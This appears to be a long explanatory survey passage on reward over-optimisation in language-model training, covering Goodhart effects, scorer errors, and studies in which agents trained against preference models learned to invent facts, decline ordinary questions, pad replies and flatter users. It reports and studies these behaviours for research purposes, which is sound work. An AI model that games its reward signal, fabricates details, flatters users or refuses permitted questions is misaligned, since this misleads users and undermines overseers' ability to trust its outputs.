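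How a reply gets a very high score depends on the tails of the distributions of quality and error. If both are normal, a very high score most likely comes from a fair amount of each. If error has a much heavier tail than quality, the score most likely comes from an enormous error, and the reply's quality is ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove corresponding results for errors that are independent of quality. As the required score rises, expected quality falls back to the average for unselected replies if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality. Expected quality instead grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit.

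An exponential error lies between the two cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. An error of any size is then 2.7 times rarer than one 0.1 smaller. Once the required score exceeds 1, raising it further makes good and bad replies rarer in the same proportion, so expected quality stays at about 0.9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. In the strong form, which can occur when the error follows a power law such as 1/x³, the top-scoring replies get worse as their scores rise.

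A simple example shows how quality can fall. Suppose the quality of replies follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer rates 999 in 1,000 replies exactly right. It overrates the other one, chosen regardless of quality, by 10 points.

| Samples (n) | Chance that at least one reply is overrated | Expected quality of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
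| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.50 |

With 100 samples, the fault seldom matters. With 1,000, there is usually an overrated reply, which gets selected whatever its quality. Results recover slightly at 10,000 because there are about ten overrated replies, and the scorer ranks them correctly relative to each other, so it selects the best of them. With a truly heavy-tailed error there would be no recovery, because larger samples would contain ever larger errors.

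### Errors that depend on quality

If the scorer's errors are independent of a reply's quality, stronger selection can lower quality from its peak but not below the average of unselected replies. So if a policy ends up worse than the reference policy, as Deriu and colleagues' agents apparently did, the scorer's errors must depend on the reply's quality.

Suppose that half of an agent's replies are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of −1. The scorer's errors are normally distributed with mean zero for both, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for good replies and 2 for bad ones. This might happen if the good replies were plain, correct answers and the bad ones were made up, some obviously and some very convincingly.

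| Replies kept | Share that are good | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0 |
| Score above 0 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Score above 2 | 25% | −0.49 |
| Score above 4 | almost none | −1.00 |

Mild selection helps because good replies score higher on average. Strong selection does harm because only the bad replies have errors large enough to produce a score above 4. This harm can occur even when the errors are not heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality and only the thickness of its tail differs. If the tail is thickest for the worst options, optimisation can make expected quality fall without limit.

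Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues measured probably occurred because the scorer's errors depend on quality. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. The clearest case was Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model whose scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

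This evidence is indirect because it concerns scores rather than errors and comes from different scorers from the ones Gao and colleagues used. The 16,000 samples are also unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one reply in a million. Kwa and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for high-scoring texts. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, but they acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse faults.

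(They illustrate dependence with an example in which quality is standard normal and the scorer errs only on replies of middling quality, between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit of expected quality under strong selection as 0. It should be 1, because a reply at the top of the middling range needs the least error to reach a given score. Either way, dependence removes the unlimited gain.)

### Replies unlike the training data

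Errors can also grow because optimisation leads the policy to produce replies that the scorer never learned to judge, a change in the data known as distribution shift.

Suppose the true quality of a reply of L words is L/100 − L²/80,000, so that longer replies are better up to 400 words and worse after that. The replies in the training data all have between 50 and 200 words. In this range, a straight line through the two ends of the curve stays within about 0.07 points of the true quality, so a scorer that learned "longer is better" would look very accurate. At 800 words, the line predicts a quality of 5.6, but the true quality is 0. A policy that learns to raise this score will write longer and longer replies.

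Gao and colleagues give a similar example, and they report over-long answers from optimised policies in other experiments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes a general pattern in which strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

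Unlike the earlier examples, distribution shift causes systematic errors, so a second scorer trained on the same short replies would probably make them too.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

| Effect | What goes wrong | Example in dialogue |
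|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for noise in it | The top-scoring of 100 replies to a question about train times is good, but less good than its score |
| Extremal | The link fails at extreme values of the measure | Longer replies were better in the training data, so the agent writes 800 words where 100 would do |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal, although the two were correlated | Well-informed people wrote longer replies, so the agent adds padding and is no better informed |
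| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the measure | An agent that wants to promote a product learns which phrases score well and wraps its sales pitch in them |

The extremal and causal examples both involve length, but extra length improved replies only in the extremal example, within the range of the data. In the causal example, knowledge produced both the length and the quality, so extra length itself never improved replies. One could distinguish the two cases by padding a short reply. If judges do not like it better, the original correlation was not causal.

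Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two kinds. The scorer may have learned too simple a rule, like the straight line above, or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary. They compare the second case to a wind gauge that gives false readings in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, if a scorer processed only the first 500 words of a reply, anything after that point could be nonsense without affecting the score.

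Whether the regressional effect belongs on the list is debatable. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that it may be just the unavoidable loss from an imperfect correlation, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The normal example supports this view, since quality never falls there. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their environment, calls the regressional effect the easiest to handle, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it. It says the extremal effect is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

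Gao and colleagues thought their curves mainly showed two of the four effects. They attributed the initial gap between proxy and gold reward to the regressional effect, which lowers the coefficient a in their formulas. They attributed the later fall in gold reward, and most of the coefficient b, to the extremal effect. On this reading, b shrinks as scorers grow because larger scorers score unfamiliar replies more accurately. They expected causal effects to look like regressional ones in their data, and adversarial effects to be absent because their models could not deliberately manipulate a scorer.

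This is an interpretation of the curves that the experiment did not test, because it did not vary the novelty of the replies separately from their scores. The interpretation is also compatible with Kwa and colleagues' explanation. If unfamiliar replies tend to be both bad and overrated, distribution shift makes the errors depend on quality.

### Whether a more accurate scorer removes the problem

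These problems shrink as the scorer becomes more accurate. A less noisy scorer overstates the quality of the chosen reply by less, and Gao and colleagues' larger scorers withstood more optimisation. A scorer with no errors on any reply the policy could reach would be safe.

High held-out accuracy can hide a rare fault. The scorer that overrates one reply in 1,000 would rank about 99.9 per cent of random pairs correctly, yet the expected quality of the reply it selects falls by 40 per cent when the number of candidates, n, rises from 100 to 1,000.

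A high correlation between score and quality doesn't guarantee safe selection either. When errors have thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. For a correlation of 0.99, this is the top 14 per cent, or roughly the best of seven. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far less strict for normal errors, at about one in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. The thick-tail rule is rough and can be too cautious. In the one-in-1,000 example, where the correlation is 0.95, the rule advises against keeping less than the top 32 per cent, but best-of-100 still beats best-of-10.

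*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that a preference model's accuracy is a weak guide to the results of training. It compares ordinary ranking accuracy, which counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, with new versions that account for how much harm each mistake would do during reinforcement learning. Across several families of language models, the new versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

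### Whether every imperfect score must fail

The opposite claim is that optimising any imperfect proxy eventually produces bad results. Wang and colleagues come close to it when they call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising under an information bottleneck. They argue that a scorer compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce.

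Compression alone does not lower quality. If the two proofs score the same, optimisation does not favour the fabricated one. Quality falls only if fabrications are easier to produce or some of them score higher. The normal example also shows that replies can keep improving indefinitely even when the score gets many rankings wrong. Failure requires errors of the kinds described above and enough optimisation for the policy to reach them.

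Shang and colleagues show that policy-gradient training can take a long time to reach replies that the scorer misjudges, because it changes a reply's log-odds in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. They prove that if a scorer errs only on replies that are sufficiently rare at the start, training on its scores gives nearly the same policy as training on true quality. The guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the errors must be exponentially rarer for longer runs, so training for longer can still go wrong. It does not cover best-of-n, where a fault that affects one reply in 1,000 will usually appear at least once among 1,000 samples.

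Some errors even help. Suppose that an agent has three replies to a question:

| Reply | True quality | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 30% |
| Bad | 0 | 69% |

The average quality is 0.16. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, the push on each reply is its probability times its advantage over the average. The push is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for the excellent reply and 0.30 × 0.34, or 0.102, for the mediocre one. Training on true quality therefore pushes the mediocre reply about 12 times as strongly as the excellent one at first, and can remain stuck near the mediocre reply for a very long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre reply 0, the average score falls to 0.01 and only the excellent reply gets a positive push.

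The proofs refute the claim that every error in a reward makes the trained agent worse. They assume a simplified policy, a single context and exact gradients, so they do not show how often helpful errors occur in real training.

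## What agents learn to exploit in a preference model

A preference model can make many kinds of error, but only those an agent reaches during training do harm. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes an experiment to identify those errors. The team trained small agents against two preference models that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Agents trained against one model made up facts, while those trained against the other avoided answering questions.

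### Two scorers with the same accuracy

The agents were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, open language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The team built the two scorers from the same models. The gold reward was the average score from two larger preference models with 8 billion parameters each. These gold models also chose the better reply in every training comparison, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

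With 20,000 comparisons each, the Qwen scorer picked the better reply 86.6 per cent of the time and the Llama scorer 79.7 per cent. To remove this advantage, the team cut the Qwen scorer's training data to 3,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, both scorers were right 79.8 per cent of the time. The team then trained each agent against each scorer for 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in three separate runs.

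The study measures both rewards in standard deviations of the scores for replies written before this training. With the two on one scale, it defines a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward / rise in proxy reward)

If proxy reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, because the gold gain is 40 per cent smaller than the proxy gain. An index above 1 means that gold reward fell.

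After 600 steps, the index was 41 per cent for the Qwen agent with the Qwen scorer and 43 per cent with the Llama scorer. For the Llama agent, the figures were 61 and 66 per cent respectively. Gold reward levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In the all-Qwen pairing, separate judge models preferred the final agent's replies to the original ones 67 per cent of the time, so the agent had improved overall. But in one run of that pairing, the index rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600, as later gains in score brought less and less real improvement.

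The index can be above zero even when an agent has not learned to exploit its scorer. These scorers correlated with gold reward at about 0.71. If score and quality are both normally distributed, selecting replies that score one standard deviation higher raises their expected quality by only about 0.71 standard deviations. Harmless noise alone would therefore give an index of roughly 29 per cent. Best-of-n, which involves no learning, gave a similar 24 to 37 per cent at a divergence of 4 nats. The figures after 600 steps are all higher, and by then the agents had moved 112 to 261 nats from the reference policy.

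The team had also suspected that an agent might more easily exploit a scorer from its own model family. Scorers did rate their own family's replies 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other scorers did, but this bias existed before any optimisation. At 4 nats, the capture index was almost the same within families as across them. The Llama agents' higher figures probably have another cause, and the team attributes them to a weaker starting point, which left less real quality to gain.

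### Inventing facts and avoiding answers

To find out what the agents had learned, the team asked them about 300 things that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest agent would reply that it cannot verify that the law exists. The team also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Agent | Scorer | Invented details about nonexistent things (%) | Ordinary questions left unanswered (%) | Ordinary questions answered correctly (%) |
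|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83 | 10 | 41 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97 | 10 | 35 |
| Qwen | Llama | 17 | 67 | 21 |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95 | 21 | 35 |
| Llama | Qwen | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama | Llama | 30 | 98 | 2 |

Agents trained against the Qwen scorer answered almost everything and invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of the tests. Agents trained against the Llama scorer did not answer 67 to 98 per cent of the ordinary questions, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

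Both agents already invented details most of the time at the start, so the Qwen scorer mainly reinforced an existing fault. The Llama scorer changed their behaviour far more. It greatly reduced invention but also made the agents nearly useless for answering simple questions.

Neither scorer could distinguish true claims from false ones, and each rewarded a different outward sign of quality. In replies written before reinforcement learning, the Qwen scorer rated invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty, while the gold models rated them about one standard deviation below. The Llama scorer gave the Qwen agent's inventions no advantage at first, and by the end of training it rated them lower. This explanation fits the Llama agent less well, because its inventions initially scored 0.56 higher than its admissions of uncertainty, yet it mostly stopped inventing.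 Advice on how to look something up may have scored higher than either.

These are estimation errors, since the gold models that labelled the data ranked honest replies higher. Questions with no true answer were rare in the training prompts, so the scorers had few examples from which to learn how to judge them. The experiment shows that two scorers with the same accuracy can train an agent towards opposite behaviours. It does not show that Qwen scorers in general reward invention, because it used only one scorer from each family in reinforcement learning, and the two were trained on different amounts of data.

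*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar problem with references. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 5 per cent in base models to 57 per cent after the last stage of training. The study compared models at successive stages without altering the reward, so it cannot show whether the reward caused the rise. Trained models also follow instructions more readily, including requests for sources they cannot check, which could explain some of the increase.

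### Formatting and length

To measure the contribution of formatting in the two-scorer experiment, the team removed headings, bold type and list markers from replies without changing the words, then scored the replies again. If the proxy reward fell by more than the gold reward, formatting accounted for some of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match. To measure the contribution of length, they compared replies to the same prompt from different runs.

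| Agent | Scorer | Unbacked reward due to formatting (%) | Unbacked reward associated with length (%) | Final reply length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 35 | 22 | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | At most 4 | 30 | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 8 | 14 | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | At most 4 | 22 | 553 |

Replies averaged about 220 tokens before training and grew longer in every pairing, even though the gold models had preferred the shorter reply in 56 per cent of the training comparisons. The length figures are correlations and overlap with the formatting figures. Length and the eight features that the team could remove by rule, including closing summaries and disclaimers, together account for at most half of the unbacked reward.

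Length played a much larger part in an earlier study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It trained 7-billion-parameter agents against preference models in three settings: long answers to general questions, technical answers labelled by upvotes, and multi-turn conversations with machine-made preferences. The study grouped replies by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured the rise in score within each band. These rises made up 2 per cent of the total gain for general questions, 53 per cent for technical answers and 27 per cent for conversations. The rest of the gain came from writing longer replies.

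They then replaced the preference model with a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. Simulated judges preferred the resulting agents to the original ones 56, 59 and 64 per cent of the time in the three settings. Agents trained against the real preference models did no better, with 58, 58 and 63 per cent. The judges may have favoured long replies, but that cannot fully explain the result. On general questions, choosing the longest of eight replies from the original agent gave longer text than training on the length-only reward, yet won only 48 per cent of comparisons.

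The two studies agree that training against a preference model lengthens replies. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because Singhal and colleagues divided up the whole gain in score, while *Rent-Seeking Language Models* divided up only the part without a matching gain in gold reward. Their labels also differed. In all three of the 2023 datasets, the longer reply was the preferred one only 56 to 63 per cent of the time. The preference models relied on length much more than that suggests, and on general questions their scores correlated with it at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that most comparisons were hard for the models to learn, and that in the easy ones, on which the models were confident, the longer reply was usually preferred.

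Current preference models reward other superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists unnecessary jargon and vague statements that touch on many points without giving specific information.

### Why sycophancy did not grow

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* also used its factual questions to test for sycophancy. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. Before training, this raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen agent and 64 for the Llama agent, counting only replies that gave either the right answer or the suggested one. Reinforcement learning changed these effects by no more than 9 points in any pairing.

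Both scorers nevertheless overrated sycophantic replies. Replies that followed the suggestion had about the same proxy reward as those that resisted it, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The team's explanation is that training does not favour a behaviour that scores no better than the alternative, even if it should score much lower.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Their result has the same form as the gradient for an agent with only two replies, with average scores in place of single ones. If a share p of the replies to a question agree with the user's mistake, then under light optimisation

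change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

where β is the strength of optimisation. If the two kinds of reply score the same on average, agreement does not rise, however badly the scorer overrates it. Under strong optimisation the averages are a less reliable guide, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores can reverse the direction.

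An average can also hide opposite effects on different questions. Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 replies that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public preference models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the formula predicts. The two-scorer experiment compared average scores across different questions, so it could have missed this kind of pattern.

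An earlier study of a commercial agent had mixed results. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, optimised replies against the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 and measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Answer sycophancy is a change in factual answers to suit a belief the user has expressed.
- Feedback sycophancy is kinder criticism of a text that the user claims to like.
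- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

Best-of-n with up to 32 samples reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The same scorer had opposite effects on mimicry, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to details of the optimisation. The two procedures also started from different agents, which matters because the averages in the formula depend on which replies the agent already gives.

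These results are compatible with the newer experiment, which took its questions from Sharma and colleagues but tested only answer sycophancy. Neither study reports that optimisation increased answer sycophancy, and the newer one did not test feedback or mimicry sycophancy, the two kinds that grew in Claude 2.

The labels also came from a different source. Claude 2's preference model learned partly from human choices, so if people prefer agreement, it was trained towards the wrong target. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

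Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people favour agreement when the user is wrong. Across three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But the margin was 23 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claim in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often.

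Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The preference training used direct methods such as DPO, so the result does not rule out larger increases from long reinforcement learning against a separate scorer.

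### Forecasting the effect of changing a scorer

If the scores of an agent's current replies determine which behaviours grow, it should be possible to calculate the effect of a new scorer before training with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, propose the following forecast for any measurable feature of a reply, such as its length:

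change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, new score − old score)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with more of the feature tend to gain more from the change of scorer. The forecast uses the covariance among replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The constant κ reflects how far training moves the agent.

Suppose an agent writes four replies to a prompt, with 0, 0, 10 and 10 list markers, and a new scorer changes their scores by −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average product of markers and score change is 2, and the product of their averages is 5 × 0.2, or 1. The covariance is the difference, 1, which is positive, so the forecast is that the agent will use more lists. The calculation requires only a sample of replies scored by both the old and new scorers.

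To test it, Wang and colleagues made eight altered versions of the Qwen scorer from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Each changed how much the scorer rewarded headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six starting agents against each altered version and a control, for 54 runs in total, and finalised all their forecasts before the first run.

Agents trained with two of the eight altered scorers wrote such long replies that 30 and 48 per cent of them hit the length limit, so the team excluded those scorers from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecast predicted the same direction of change for every agent in 20 cases, and all 20 predictions were correct after 200 steps. The forecast also explained 82 per cent of the variation in how much headings, list markers and length changed. Including the two excluded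 scorers made little difference.

A more obvious method is to delete a feature from replies and predict from the drop in score. This explained 50 per cent overall but only 7 per cent for length, where the covariance explained 84 per cent. A scorer that gives headings more weight may also raise the scores of longer replies, which tend to contain them, and deleting the headings does not reveal this.

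The 82 per cent slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the team fitted κ to the results. In a stricter test, the team reused those values of κ for three real replacements: two Qwen scorers with more training data and one Llama scorer. The forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66 per cent of the variation.

Forecasts of unbacked reward became inaccurate sooner. Over steps 20 to 30, they ranked the six altered scorers by their effect on unbacked reward in almost perfect agreement with the observed ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the scorers that had looked best were mostly the worst. The observed ranking also reversed, so a short trial run would have been just as misleading. The ranking of the three real replacements did not reverse. Wang and colleagues found that agents moved furthest from their starting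 point when the new scorer valued headings less. This may explain the reversal, but a follow-up test only partly supported that explanation.

### Larger models and longer conversations

The two-scorer experiment and the forecasting study both used agents of under 2 billion parameters and single-turn training, but some of the faults also occur in larger models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that in three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training, then stayed level in the next stage, which used no preference model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a preference model doubled the average reply length of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

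The size of the effects probably depends on the scorer. The team that ran the two-scorer experiment found that, under best-of-64, the capture index was 42 per cent for scorers trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17 per cent for those trained on 80,000. Commercial developers can afford better scorers, so their agents may gain less unbacked reward from the same amount of optimisation. Commercial scorers are even less likely to have the same particular faults, since these differed between two scorers in the same size range with the same accuracy.

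Long conversations give an agent more information about what a user believes and would like to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people and found that models tended to be more agreeable when given that context. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while long analytical text unrelated to the user slightly reduced it.

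Content therefore seems to matter more than length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes another researcher's trial in which the same pattern appeared. The length of a conversation reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters, while earlier turns in which the model had agreed with or corrected the user had a much larger effect.

These studies measured finished models, so they cannot show how much of the behaviour came from optimising a preference score. The nearest evidence on the scores themselves comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found that preference models favoured agreement on slightly more questions when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user merely suggested one. Even the challenges came in short exchanges. The forecasting method could in principle be applied to long conversations, because it works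 on replies to any context, but its published tests do not include them.

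## What the KL penalty does and does not prevent

The usual safeguard against over-optimisation is the KL penalty, which reduces the agent's reward as it moves away from the reference policy. The agents in the two-scorer experiment trained under such a penalty and still learned to invent facts or avoid questions. The penalty works well against failures that require text the reference policy would almost never write, but is much weaker against faults the reference policy already shows fairly often.

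### The penalised objective and its solution

Training with the penalty aims to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the price, in points of score, of each nat of divergence. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives at the end of the reply. Each token along the way costs β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.

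This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over replies from π, so they combine into one:

E[ r − β log(π / π_ref) ] = −β · E[ log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ) ]

The product π_ref · exp(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values for all possible replies add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

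For context x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the reference policy with each reply reweighted by exp(score/β), and Z(x) is the normalising constant. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Z(x) cancels when one compares two replies:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

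With a KL penalty of weight β, a reward lead of β points multiplies a reply's odds by about 2.7. Without a penalty, an agent choosing between two replies ends up giving nearly all the probability to the higher-scoring one, however small its lead. If β is 0.5, the two replies start out equally likely and one leads by one point, the best policy gives the higher-scoring reply 88 per cent of the time.

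No one can add up Z(x) over every possible reply, so in practice training approaches π* by sampling, and it may stop well short.

### A rare bad reply under strong and weak penalties

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the same solution and gives an example in which it goes wrong. An agent has three possible replies to a prompt, each scored 60 per cent on true quality and 40 per cent on a spurious feature that people in the training data happened to reward.

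| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the reference policy's own replies the scorer looks sound, since score and quality have a correlation of 0.88. But the bad reply scores 0.02 more than the good one. Gans proves that average quality falls to 0.4 as β approaches zero. Applying the formula at intermediate strengths shows how it gets there:

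| β | Good reply | Middling reply | Bad reply | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

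With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces the middling reply with the good one. Once the middling reply has almost disappeared, the score can rise further only if the bad reply replaces the good one. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.005 raises the average score by 0.012 but reduces quality by 0.295.

The bad reply starts out 24.5 times less likely than the good reply and scores only slightly higher, so it becomes the more likely of the two only when β falls below about 0.006. A larger scoring error would require a much stronger penalty. If the bad reply scored 1.0 instead of 0.64, it would make up 59 per cent of replies even at β = 0.1. A developer therefore needs some idea of how large the scorer's errors are to choose a safe β.

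### An early test with human users

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tested the penalty on chatbots that learned from users' reactions. The team first collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They then defined a reward from seven signals with roughly equal weights:

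- positive sentiment in the user's messages
- a change from negative to positive sentiment
- the length of the conversation
- the number of words the user typed
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha"
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the agent's reply
- whether the agent asked a question, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

The agent could earn the question reward without any help from the user, and the team recognised that this made it easy to exploit.

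Training used only the recorded exchanges, so the agents could not try new replies and see how people responded. They were trained with Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and the agent chooses words with high estimates. Estimates are noisy for words that seldom appear in the recordings, so choosing the highest favours overestimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try these words and the low rewards would correct the estimates, but here nothing corrected them. The agents could therefore go wrong both by exploiting flaws in the reward and by exploiting errors in the network's estimates of it.

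The team put the trained agents online, where 90 crowdworkers talked to them and gave 718 ratings. Each agent's total combines ratings for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, all on seven-point scales.

| Agent | Quality | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning that picks among words sampled from the untrained model | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
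| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL penalty and a softer learning rule | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |

(The first agent's five ratings add up to 10.92, so its printed total of 11.91 is probably a misprint, and the true gain from the penalty is about a point larger.)

The fairest comparison is between 11.91 and 13.98, because the agent that scored 14.67 also used a learning rule less prone to overestimates. The totals have margins of error of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 points, but the penalised agents as a group were significantly better than the others.

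The conversations differed more clearly than the ratings. Without the penalty, the agent asked a question at every turn and always used the full 30 tokens allowed. One of its replies began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." With the penalty, the agent wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite, presumably because people in the recordings had responded well to that tone.

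The second row of the table shows that restricting the agent to likely words was not enough. That agent sampled candidate words from the untrained model and picked the one with the highest estimate. Jaques and colleagues attribute its poor ratings to the network drifting during training, which left it with unrealistic estimates even for normal language.

The KL penalty prevented the damage that the unpenalised agent suffered. Users also reacted better to the penalised agents than to the untrained model, but did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in ratings to rewards that do not fully capture what makes a conversation good.

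Second, the team trained penalised agents on one signal at a time, and the results depended heavily on the signal:

| Reward | Quality | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.47 | 4.05 | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | 2.29 | 4.31 | 14.71 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 3.47 | 13.00 |
| User laughter | 1.96 | 3.56 | 12.98 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 1.93 | 3.50 | 12.43 |

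Rewarding similarity gave the lowest quality and total scores of the eight single rewards. Similarity is the closest of the eight to response selection, because it measures how well a reply matches its context. The quality ratings have margins of 0.3 to 0.4, so similarity was not clearly worse than laughter, but it scored more than half a point below sentiment. The agent trained without the penalty had crudely exploited the reward for asking questions, but with the penalty, the same reward produced the most fluent agent of all. The penalty kept the questions grammatical, and users apparently did not mind them.

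### Whether the penalty does more than stopping early

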